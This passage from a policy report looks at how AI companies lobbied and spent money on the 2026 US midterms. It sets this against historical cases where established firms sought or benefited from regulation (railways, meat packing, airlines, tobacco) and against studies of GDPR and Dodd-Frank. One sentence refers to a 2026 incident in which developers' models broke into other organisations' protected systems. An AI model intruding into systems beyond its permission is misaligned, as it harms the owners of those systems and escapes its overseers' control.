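| Public First | Stricter oversight | Anthropic, about $40 million; Amodei, $1 million | More than $63 million |
| Meta's two groups | Influence over state elections | Meta, $65 million, of which it took back $25 million | Not known |

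NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the first two spending totals. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports the large gifts to Leading the Future, and the newspaper's *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Meta's plans. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have conventional corporate committees that give to both parties, and Nvidia has none.

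Public First Action, a nonprofit, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. The gift can still increase election spending, because the nonprofit can use it to pay for other work and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

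*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale was another of Leading the Future's donors. His warning about Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to go against his interests as an Anthropic shareholder, but he was also helping to pay for a campaign against strict regulation.

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, yet its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future. OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the group, although the *Los Angeles Times* mentions reports that OpenAI's global policy chief helped to conceive it. Brockman's gift may show the preferences of OpenAI's leaders more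 accurately than the company's endorsements do, since endorsements are free.

The victory had other drawbacks. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman abandoned a second gift of $25 million. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, while ten of Public First's 17 won. These results are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Some winners may not follow its wishes. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules. A better argument for its continuing power is that a group needs far fewer allies to block a bill than to pass one. Its spokesman,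 Jesse Hunt, pointed to this after the election when he said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

### Positions that commercial interest does not explain

Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024 is the clearest case of a developer backing a rule that would have hurt its business. The bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI as on OpenAI, and xAI, which was still catching up, had less revenue to cover the cost of complying. Musk was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI at the time and may have liked the idea of regulating it, but his support was also consistent with his warnings about AI over the previous decade.

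Cohere's signature on the EU code also goes against the prediction that a smaller developer will avoid fixed costs. The most likely reason it signed is that it sells to banks and governments, which prefer suppliers that can prove they follow the rules. That reason is still commercial, which shows how easily a theory of self-interest can explain a decision after failing to predict it.

Anthropic is harder to judge. Its demands for regulation have grown along with its revenue. In 2024, when it was fairly small, it asked California to weaken SB 1047. In 2026, as the market leader, it asked for compulsory testing and a power to block models. The capture theory predicts this pattern, but models also became much more dangerous over those two years, so a company that had always followed the evidence would have changed its requests in the same way.

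Anthropic's opposition to preemption is better evidence of sincerity, at least until October 2026. A company that sells throughout the country would save money if Congress overrode state laws. Anthropic opposed the moratorium anyway, when the administration wanted it and most of the industry was lobbying for it. It gained little commercially except a better reputation with customers and employees who care about safety. Its draft bill moved it some way back towards the position expected from its commercial interests.

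### Why OpenAI changed its position in 2026

OpenAI's change between July and September 2026 was too quick for a gradual shift in its market position to explain. New evidence of danger fits the timing better. Forkast links the change to the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face hack. Lehane's proposals also fit this explanation. He wanted a law requiring developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models had broken into, a duty that closely matches what had just happened at OpenAI. But the company might have expected such a law anyway and decided to help write it, as it had done in California and New York.

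Public opinion is an equally well-supported explanation, partly because of what Lehane himself said. He told Bordelon in May that government involvement would give the public confidence in the technology, and he presented fairly strong safety rules as a way to halt or reverse the growing opposition to AI. In the NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The reaction to the Bores race showed that OpenAI's employees were restless too.

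The lawsuits explain less of OpenAI's position. Eight states sued the company in October, after Lehane had published his September essay, and asked a court to stop it from testing more advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. But Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI already faced private claims over alleged harms, so its lawyers had good reason to want a clear national standard that the company could prove it had met. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had supported a state bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability if their systems caused critical harm, but the essay did not ask for such protection.

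OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and investors like predictable rules. This explains why it has long preferred a single national law, but not why it suddenly accepted stricter laws. It was already preparing the sale in June, when it published a plan that gave evaluators no power to block a release. Talk of slowing down can also frighten investors. AI shares fell around the world on 14 September after several company leaders called for a slower pace.

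The least convincing explanation for Lehane's plan is that OpenAI wants to strengthen its lead. David Sacks thinks OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that restrain competitors that are falling behind. But Lehane proposed to exempt start-ups, defended open models, and expected developers around the world to approach the capabilities of today's most advanced models. His plan would mostly restrain OpenAI's closest competitors, including Anthropic, which earns more than OpenAI. OpenAI could still gain if the rules slowed Anthropic, but it wouldn't need them if it were confident of its lead.

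Danger and public opinion are therefore the most likely causes. They are hard to separate because the same incidents frightened both OpenAI's researchers and the public, but they predict different behaviour later. If the public loses interest in AI safety while models continue to become more dangerous, a company that was responding to the danger will keep asking for strict rules, while one that was responding to public opinion will stop.

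### Whether technology companies seek regulatory moats

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wrote in 2025 that the technology industry had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". A regulatory moat is a rule that keeps competitors out. If he is right, the lobbying that critics accuse Anthropic of would be unusual for its industry.

Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* offers little evidence for the claim. It cites an article in which Lina Khan, later the head of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that Amazon had grown by finding ways around antitrust law. The article shows that one company used existing rules cleverly, which does not establish how often technology companies asked for new ones.

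There are counterexamples. In 2013 Amazon supported a bill that would have made online sellers collect sales tax in other states, which its smaller rival eBay opposed. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg proposed that large platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had systems for removing unlawful material, which Facebook had already built at great expense. He suggested lighter duties for smaller platforms, as Anthropic later did for smaller AI developers. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for AI licensing in 2023, two years before Ball wrote.

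His claim still describes most of the industry's record on AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have mainly asked for fewer rules or for uniform ones, as did OpenAI for much of 2024 and 2025. The exceptions come mostly from the two companies whose main business is selling access to frontier models. They would gain most from rules that keep competitors out, but they also see the most dangerous models first. Since 2025 both have backed exemptions for smaller developers, which would spare start-ups but not a large competitor such as Meta.

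## Four industries in which established firms sought or gained from regulation

Companies asked for federal rules, or learned to profit from them, long before the technology industry existed. Economists and historians have debated four American examples: railways, meat packing, airlines and cigarettes.

### Railways and trucking

In the 1880s many American farms and coal mines had only one railway within reach, and it could charge them monopoly prices. Between Chicago and the big eastern cities, several railways competed for freight. They formed cartels to keep rates up, but members often broke the agreements and rates fluctuated widely. A railway might therefore charge more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line.

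The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned that practice in most circumstances. It also required railways to publish their rates, prohibited them from sharing traffic or revenue among themselves, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce the rules.

Historians long credited the federal law regulating railways to farmers and other shippers. In 1965 Gabriel Kolko argued instead that the railways had been the most important advocates of federal regulation. According to Harbeson's summary in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1967), Kolko reasoned that the railways wanted the government to provide the steady rates and profits that their own cartels could not, and expected a federal regulator to be friendlier than the states. Kolko conceded that the railways had not started the movement for regulation and that no law could have passed without some shippers' support.

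After 1887, short-distance railway rates fell and long-distance rates rose moderately. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) shows how one clause of the Act could have caused both changes. Suppose a railway carries 100 tons on each kind of route, at $10 a ton for the short journey and $6 for the long one, and takes in $1,600. If the law makes it charge the same for both and it settles on $8.50, it takes in $1,700, as long as it keeps its freight. A railway that raised its long-distance rate alone would have lost the traffic to its rivals, but the law pushed all of them to raise it together.

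Whether railways gained depended on how much long-distance freight they lost at the higher price, so Gilligan and colleagues used share prices in two short periods to infer what investors expected. The first was October and November 1886, when the Supreme Court's *Wabash* decision stopped states from regulating interstate traffic and so made a federal law more likely. The second was April and May 1887, when the ICC began work. Over the two periods, shares in coal companies, which shipped over short distances, rose 15.8% more than general market conditions would predict. Five groups of railways gained between 2.3% and 13.1%.

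The railways that gained most from the law were in regions where returns were already high, a sign of local monopolies. This is evidence against the view of Kolko's followers that the law worked by stabilising cartels, because in that case the railways with the least stable cartels should have gained most.

Two periods of two months are weak evidence for a theory, since other news could have moved the shares. When Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1990) published the final version, they reported that the ICC's early rulings had reversed some of the railways' gains, which did not fit their explanation. They still thought that the law had served several interests at once. Their *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989) attributed this to the way Congress worked, since committees could veto proposals and a bill needed a majority in both chambers. Short-distance shippers were strong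 in the House and railways in the Senate, so neither could get a law without the other.

Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, doubted that local railway interests had mattered so much. In 1886 the House voted 134 to 104 for a bill that was fairly hard on the railways over a milder one. Members from the former Confederate states backed the harder bill 57 to 4, and without their votes it would have lost 100 to 77. A member's general voting record on questions such as money and big business predicted his vote better than the railway capital or farmland values in his district did.

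This work has discredited most of Kolko's argument about who drove the law. The railway historian Maury Klein, quoted on the free-market blog MasterResource, concluded that the capture thesis "has been pretty thoroughly demolished". An essay on Econlib, an online economics library, argues that Kolko confused a wish for protection with a wish for uniform rules. Railways that crossed many states might accept stricter regulation in exchange for a single set of rules, much as OpenAI did when it asked for one national standard. The share prices still suggest that railways did quite well out of the law, even though others had demanded it.

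The 1887 Act did not stop anyone from building a competing line. The railways obtained much stronger protection in 1935, this time against trucks. According to Moore's *Trucking Deregulation*, Congress put interstate trucking under the ICC after lobbying by state regulators, the ICC itself and especially the railways, which were losing freight to trucks. Truckers who could document that they were already in business automatically received a certificate. New firms had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required their service, which was extremely difficult.

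Truckers also had to file their rates 30 days in advance, which gave railways notice of any price cut. Any competitor could read the filing and protest, and the ICC would then normally suspend the new rate, according to the same Econlib article.

Supporters of the system argued that without entry control truckers would ruin each other and leave some places without service, according to *Issues in Regulating Interstate Motor Carriers*, a report by Congress's audit office. The later fall in prices is evidence against them. The ICC began to loosen its control in 1978, and rates for full truckloads fell by about 25% between 1977 and 1982, according to Econlib's *History of Regulation*. The recession of the early 1980s probably explains part of that fall. Truckers were already in financial trouble when Congress imposed the controls during the Depression, but the controls remained long after it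 ended.

### Meat packing

Chicago's big meat packers, including Armour, Swift and Morris, grew rich in the 1870s and 1880s by slaughtering animals on an industrial scale and shipping the meat in refrigerated railway cars. Retail meat prices fell by 6% to 8% a year between 1883 and 1889. But European governments banned American pork, citing the parasitic disease trichinosis, and exports of American meat fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. At home, butchers who could not match Chicago's prices told the public that the packers' meat was diseased.

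*The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1992) traces the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 to local slaughterhouses that were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef, and to farmers who feared the Chicago packers' buying power. Libecap found no sign of a serious health problem with beef at the time (quoted in Mises Wiki, *Meat packing*). On this account, small firms were using a health scare against large ones.

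The large meatpackers turned federal inspection to their advantage. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) describes how their lobbyist removed the most expensive requirements from an earlier bill in 1890. The 1891 law gave the packers free federal inspection, and the official stamp let them charge an extra eighth to a quarter of a cent for each product. By the mid-1890s, federal inspectors examined 76% of the beef and 52% of the pork that crossed state or national borders. But the inspectors condemned diseased animals at the packers' expense, a loss that uninspected rivals avoided.

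The better-known law of 1906 followed Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described rats and rotten meat in the Chicago plants. Meat sales fell, and Senator Albert Beveridge proposed stricter inspection that the packers would pay for. The packers mainly fought over who would pay for it. Their spokesman, Thomas Wilson, told the House that they had no objection to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also asked Congress to bring smaller firms under inspection, because they had "a tremendous advantage" while they avoided it. The packers' allies in the House rewrote the bill so that taxpayers paid, and the Senate gave way.

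The number of packers selling across state lines then fell by two-thirds, from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Small firms had to rebuild their plants, for instance to make different kinds of lard in separate facilities, while the Chicago plants needed few changes. The industry estimated that the law added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat, about a quarter of the total. Armour's profits rose from 6% of its net worth in 1906 to more than 9% in 1910.

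Free inspection failed to help small firms, even though a fee would have burdened them most, because Congress gave the Department of Agriculture only a limited sum each year to pay for it. If the department decided that a plant was too small to justify an inspector, the plant had to stop selling to other states.

Newman's figures probably overstate the damage. A packer that stopped selling across state lines could still sell within its own state, so the missing 623 firms did not all close. The estimate of the effect on prices came from packers, who had reason to blame the government for expensive meat. The Chicago firms' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, but Europe placed huge wartime orders during those years. The share had fallen to 58% by 1929, after refrigerated lorries had made it easier to slaughter animals near the farm.

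Kolko thought that the packers had wanted the 1906 law to use against small competitors. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, disagrees, and finds that they spent most of the period defending themselves against other people's bills. Other historians regard the law as a public health measure. Newman admits that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, but thinks that home freezers and better transport would have reduced the danger anyway. Most people who bought meat in 1906 did not own a freezer until decades later, so these changes would have done little to protect them at the time.

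### Airlines

In the 1930s American airlines depended on government mail contracts, and some made extremely low bids to win a route. Their trade association asked Congress for a regulator, arguing that unrestricted competition would bankrupt the industry and make flying less safe. In 1938 Congress created the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), with power over routes and fares.

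The 16 established "trunk" airlines, which flew the main routes, received permanent certificates. A new airline had to pass the same test of public convenience and necessity as a new trucker, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that the public already had enough flights. The CAB licensed some small airlines for minor routes, but it admitted no new trunk airlines in the next 40 years. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start scheduled services and granted none. Meanwhile, mergers reduced the original 16 to about ten.

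An airline that never crossed a state line did not need the CAB's permission, so flights within a single state gave a rare indication of what CAB regulation cost passengers. Pacific Southwest flew within California and Southwest within Texas. In 1975 a Senate subcommittee compared their fares with CAB-regulated fares on routes of similar length.

| Route | Miles | Fare |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco (within California) | 338 | $18.75 |
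| Chicago–Minneapolis (CAB) | 339 | $38.89 |
| Dallas–Houston (within Texas) | 239 | $23.15, or $13.89 off-peak |
| Los Angeles–Las Vegas (CAB) | 236 | $28.70 |

California had its own agency to regulate fares on the cheaper flights. When large interstate airlines flew the same routes, federal and state officials clashed over who set the price, and the dispute reached the appeals court judge Wilkey in *The People of the State of California*. The CAB's defenders pointed out that the in-state airlines flew busy routes, often in good weather, and did not have to serve small towns.

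Much of the gap came from how many people were on each plane. The CAB's airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights, better meals and more legroom. Suppose a flight costs $3,000 to operate. An airline that fits in 150 seats and fills two-thirds of them spends $30 a passenger, while one that fills half of 120 seats spends $50. The CAB kept fares high, but the airlines spent much of the extra money competing for passengers. Airline employees also gained, because an airline with no cheap competitors could afford higher wages.

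Most airlines and their unions opposed deregulation. They lost, although by Stigler's reasoning a compact industry should beat a scattered public. Prices were rising quickly in the 1970s, and politicians could offer voters cheaper flights without spending public money. Senator Edward Kennedy's hearings in 1975 gave them a simple example in the lower fares in California. Presidents Ford and Carter both took up deregulation, and consumer groups and free-market conservatives supported it.

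Airlines then split over deregulation. United, the largest, backed it because the CAB had for years given the best new routes to its smaller rivals. Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to run the CAB in 1977, and Kahn began to approve discount fares and new routes under the existing law, so airlines could no longer count on the old protection even if Congress did nothing. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978.

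Moore (1982) reported four years later that airfares were "down sharply". Economists still disagree about how much of the long decline in fares the law caused, because jets had been making flying cheaper since the 1950s. There is less doubt that the CAB had protected the older airlines. Braniff stopped flying in 1982, and Eastern and Pan American in 1991. Later mergers left four airlines with most of the domestic market, so removing the barrier did not keep the industry competitive permanently.

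### Tobacco

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, was one of the companies that had brought the case. The month before the ruling, it announced that it was open to some regulation. It then spent nine years working for a law that would give the FDA that power.

Health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also wanted the law, which makes this an unusually clear example of Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers". Reynolds and most other tobacco companies lobbied against it. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* calculated that Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, accounted for $83 million of the $155 million that the industry had spent on lobbying since 2003.

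Philip Morris supported FDA regulation of tobacco but tried to shape the bill. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009), written before the law passed, describes how the company met congressional staff, helped to write legislation and threatened to kill a draft that left it exposed to certain lawsuits. One doctor who had long studied the industry suggested calling the bill that Barker examined the "Marlboro Protection Act". The bill let the FDA set standards for what cigarettes contained, but only Congress could ban them or require the removal of all their nicotine. It also banned flavourings except menthol and stopped the FDA from raising the minimum buying age above 18.

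Rivals thought the bill would help Marlboro in two ways, by limiting advertising and by imposing compliance costs. Bob Levy of the free-market Cato Institute told Investor's Business Daily that the advertising limits would "lock in" Philip Morris's market share, because they make it hard for a smaller brand to win smokers over. In the same article, a spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded that the bill could strengthen the company. On compliance, Marc Scheineson, a lawyer quoted in Alston & Bird's *Marc Scheineson Quoted by Dow Jones* (2009), thought Philip Morris was "rolling the dice" that it could survive FDA demands that some weaker competitors could not. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reported that after President Obama signed the law in June 2009, competitors were still complaining that it would entrench the market leader.

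The prediction about market share has not held up well. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes in 2009 and somewhat less than half 15 years later. Marlboro's share, which had been growing before the law, stayed close to 42%. Reynolds became a stronger competitor by buying Lorillard, the maker of Newport, in 2015. Total cigarette sales in the United States also fell sharply over this period.

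The law affected new products more than existing ones. Any tobacco product that was not on sale on 15 February 2007 needed the FDA's permission, unless its maker could show that it was substantially equivalent to one that was. Marlboro could stay on sale without review, but a new product had to be reviewed even if it was less harmful.

This requirement did not cover e-cigarettes until 2016, when the FDA extended its rules to them. By 2018 Juul, a start-up, dominated the American market, and Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of it. After the FDA began reviewing e-cigarettes, it rejected applications for hundreds of thousands of products, many of them flavoured liquids from small companies. In 2021 it authorised its first e-cigarette, made by Reynolds, which had fought the law. But unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, mostly from China, continued to sell widely, so the review process favoured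 large companies only over small ones that obeyed the law.

Public health improved, though it is hard to say how much the law contributed. About 21% of American adults smoked in 2009 and about 11% in 2023, and smoking among high-school pupils almost disappeared. But smoking had been falling for decades, and higher taxes, indoor smoking bans and the switch to e-cigarettes also reduced it. Some of the law's strongest powers went unused. Courts blocked the FDA's first graphic warnings for cigarette packets, and the government withdrew a proposed ban on menthol cigarettes in January 2025. Congress itself raised the buying age to 21 in 2019.

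Barker feared that the law would overwhelm the FDA and let Philip Morris benefit from the agency's good name. Other critics worried that smokers would think an "FDA-regulated" cigarette was safe. The law's supporters could reply that Congress had been rejecting such bills for years, so the alternative in 2009 was another decade with no law rather than a tougher one.

### Control of entry and control of quality

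These laws gave officials very different reasons for turning a new competitor away.

| Law | Grounds for refusing a newcomer | What happened to newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 1938 | The public had enough service | No new trunk airline in 40 years |
| Trucking, 1935 | The public had enough service | Few new certificates |
| Meat, 1906 | A dirty plant, or no inspector to send | Two-thirds of interstate packers left that market |
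| Tobacco, 2009 | The product did not meet a public health test | Most e-cigarette applications failed |
| Railways, 1887 | None | Anyone could still build a line |

Airlines and trucking are the clearest cases of protection, because regulators decided whether the market needed another firm. An established company could object to a new entrant solely on the grounds that it would take its customers. Prices fell in both industries after Congress loosened the rules.

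Meat inspection and the tobacco law controlled quality. Officials could refuse a product because it was dangerous, but not because shoppers already had enough choice. Large companies and the public still both gained from some of these rules, so it matters how many of the firms that left the market had been selling something harmful.

Amodei's plan for AI belongs with the quality rules, because the government could block a model for being dangerous but not for competing with Claude. But a quality rule can turn into control of entry. American meat packers lost access to customers in other states when the government had too few inspectors, and the same could happen to AI developers if a law required tests and the government could not test everyone promptly. The tobacco law protected incumbents by exempting products already on sale. An AI law that reviewed only new models would also protect incumbents,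 but the advantage would fade much faster, because few people want to use a two-year-old model, whereas Marlboro has sold well for decades.

These histories cannot show how often regulation protects incumbents. People remember the CAB because it protected airlines so thoroughly and because a comparison with California happened to make the cost visible. Suppose 10 of 100 safety laws protected large firms and historians wrote books about four of those 10. A reader of those books would find capture in every case and learn nothing about the other 90. Critics of regulation rarely mention that American carmakers fought compulsory airbags for about two decades and lost.

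The bias can also run the other way. A company that never opened because of a licensing rule leaves no records, and without a comparison like California, nobody may notice that prices are too high. More famous examples on either side would not settle the question. A fairer test would select rules to study before anyone knew their results, then compare the firms they covered with similar firms they did not cover.

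## Measured effects of regulation on small firms and new entrants

To measure how a rule affects small firms, economists compare them with similar firms that the rule does not cover. Suppose a new European law takes effect and the number of software firms founded in Europe falls from 1,000 a year to 800. If the American number falls from 1,000 to 900 over the same period, half of Europe's fall probably had another cause, and the law reduced the number of new European firms by about 100 a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both places would have changed by the same amount without the law, and that the law did not also affect American firms.

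### Europe's data protection law

Economists have studied the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on competition especially closely. The regulation took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after the EU adopted it. Companies need a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data, and they must let people see, correct and delete the data held about them. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

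The effects of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, are hard to measure because there are few unaffected firms to compare with, which Johnson (2023) identifies as a main obstacle in *Economic research on privacy regulation*. The law covers any company that serves people in Europe, and many firms changed their practices everywhere to avoid the cost of running two systems.

Websites hire outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 websites during 2018 while appearing to visit from France. They measured concentration by squaring each vendor's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A market split equally between two vendors scores 5,000, and one split equally among 100 scores 100.

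| Change since just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

After the GDPR took effect, websites mostly dropped small vendors. When a website that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Fixed compliance costs may be one reason. Another may be that websites share responsibility under the GDPR for what their vendors do with visitors' data, which could have made familiar vendors look safer.

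The rise in concentration had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Competition may have recovered, or websites may have stopped worrying about the law. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020. The comparison with early 2018 is also flawed because websites had been adding about 6% more vendors a year and might have had more by December without the law.

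*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Google, which already dominated the vendor market, increased its overall share slightly, from 29.7% to 30.0%. Its share rose by 1.4 percentage points in visitor analytics, from about 39%, and fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players. Google's services lost business, but less than the rest of the market did.

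Peukert and colleagues also found that less popular websites cut their vendors the most, which suggests that the law burdened small organisations more. Websites outside Europe with no European audience made cuts too, although the law did not apply to them. The researchers are cautious about attributing all of the cuts to the law. However, piracy websites, which ignore most laws, did not significantly change their use of vendors, and this supports the view that the law played a part.

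A more recent review, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), concludes that the GDPR left the structure of the web-tracking industry largely unchanged, though it may have increased concentration.

### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The number of apps available fell by about a third during 2018, from a peak of 2.8 million, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47%. The researchers attribute both declines to the GDPR.

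The evidence that the law caused apps to leave the store is weak. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. A difference-in-differences calculation on those figures would show little or no effect. Janßen and colleagues infer that the law affected developers everywhere, but the figures would look the same if something unrelated to the law had removed apps everywhere.

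Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, propose that Google's removal of old and low-quality apps from its store was such a cause. Google had already begun the clean-up, and more than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, about the same rate as before. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave in the quarter after the law took effect (29.7% against 15.6%). But Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules, so the clean-up could have produced the same pattern.

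Users probably lost little when these apps disappeared, because the apps accounted for only about 3% of usage. The fall in new apps matters more because some of the missing apps would have been popular. Janßen and colleagues found that 40% fewer new apps reached 100,000 installations. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. That decline began before May 2018, which could mean that developers anticipated the law or that the app market was maturing.

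In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The law therefore reduced the number of apps, but probably by much less than the headline figures suggest.

### Studies with better comparisons

Johnson's review includes several studies with more convincing comparison groups. One found that the number of venture capital deals for EU technology firms fell by 26% relative to the United States, and that young firms were affected most. That figure may be too high, because any investment that moved from the EU to the United States would have lowered the EU total and raised the American one. Another study compared sectors within Britain and found that 12% fewer firms entered and 13% more left in those that the data protection regulator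 watched closely.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Frey and Presidente found that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore more of the burden. This supports the critics' argument about fixed costs, though the effect was fairly modest.

None of these studies measures what the privacy was worth. By the law's second year, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. Reducing the collection of personal data was one of the law's purposes, though an economist might count the drop as lost output. Johnson cites a single attempt to put a price on the benefit. Before the law took effect, researchers asked Polish university students what they would pay for four of its rights, and the answers came to €6.50 a month. If all 450 million people in the EU valued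 those rights equally, they would be worth about €35 billion a year. However, a hypothetical question put to students in one country is a poor guide to what people across the EU would pay. Annual surveys of Norwegian students also found that they felt no more in control of their data after the law than before.

### Small American banks after the financial crisis

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis, and critics soon blamed it for driving small banks out of business. Marshall Lux and Robert Greene of Harvard calculated in 2015 that community banks' share of the industry's assets had fallen almost twice as fast since the Act as in the four years before it. More than 100 new banks opened in a typical year before the crisis, but almost none did afterwards.

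Small banks are vulnerable to fixed costs. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis estimated in 2013 that if new rules forced banks with less than $50 million in assets to hire two more employees each, an additional third of them would become unprofitable. The estimate was hypothetical and did not measure how many people the banks actually had to hire.

The decline of small banks also began long before Dodd-Frank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, counted 17,901 banks and savings institutions in 1984 and 7,357 in 2011. Many states once stopped banks from opening branches, which protected small local banks from larger ones. As states and then Congress lifted these limits in the 1980s and 1990s, banks bought one another and merged. Some of the small banks that disappeared had therefore depended on earlier rules that limited competition.

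A comparison of the years before and after 2010 also reflects the recession and very low interest rates, which reduce what a bank can earn by lending out deposits. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, used data from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how many banks would have opened in those conditions under the old rules. They concluded that at least 75% of the fall in new banks would have happened without the new rules. Congress relaxed parts of Dodd-Frank in 2018 and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, yet only about ten new banks a year opened between 2019 and 2024, so neither regulation nor economic conditions seems to explain the fall completely.

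Parts of Dodd-Frank favoured small banks. The Act capped the fee that banks with at least $10 billion in assets could charge shops for a debit card payment. These banks' average fee fell from about 44 cents to 24 cents, while smaller banks could keep charging the old rate. However, Christa Bouwman and her colleagues found that banks just below the $10 billion threshold grew more slowly, apparently to avoid crossing it.

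### When governments opened a market

Some government action has helped new firms by giving them access to technology an incumbent controlled. In the 1950s AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, made its own equipment and owned the laboratory where the transistor was invented. In 1956 the government settled an antitrust case against Bell with a decree that required it to license all 7,820 of its existing patents royalty-free. The decree also barred Bell from most businesses other than telecommunications.

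Martin Watzinger and colleagues measured the decree's effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). New patents cite the older ones they build on, so they compared citations of Bell's patents with citations of other companies' patents from the same year and field of technology. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that other firms' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17%, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies. Bell's patents had already made its inventions public, but the decree let small firms use them without paying royalties, risking a lawsuit or negotiating with Bell.

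The decree had no such effect in telecommunications. Bell still bought nearly all its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a rival could use Bell's patents to make a better telephone but had almost nobody to sell it to.

AT&T did not let customers attach other companies' devices to its network, and said this protected the network from damage. That began to change with the Carterfone, which linked an ordinary telephone handset to a two-way radio so that people working far from a telephone could make calls. Thomas Carter, a Texan businessman, had sold about 3,500 of them. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AT&T could not ban a device that did no harm.

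AT&T then required customers with outside devices to rent a protective connector from the telephone company, which made competing products more expensive. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced the connector with a registration system. Manufacturers could sell answering machines, fax machines, modems and other devices without AT&T's permission if the devices passed published technical tests, and customers could plug them into a standard socket. The tests were a fixed cost, like an audit, but a firm that paid for them gained access to the whole national network. It is hard to say how much of the growth in these devices the FCC caused, because electronics were becoming cheaper anyway and no otherwise similar country kept the old rule for comparison.

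The 1984 law on generic drugs, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act, made it cheaper for new manufacturers to meet drug approval rules. Since 1962, manufacturers had had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. A firm that wanted to copy a drug after its patent expired often had to repeat expensive trials that the original had already passed. About 150 off-patent drugs had no generic version. The 1984 law let a generic manufacturer rely on the original trials if it could show that its copy delivered the same ingredient into the blood at the same rate and in the same amount. A study of a few dozen healthy volunteers was often enough to show this.

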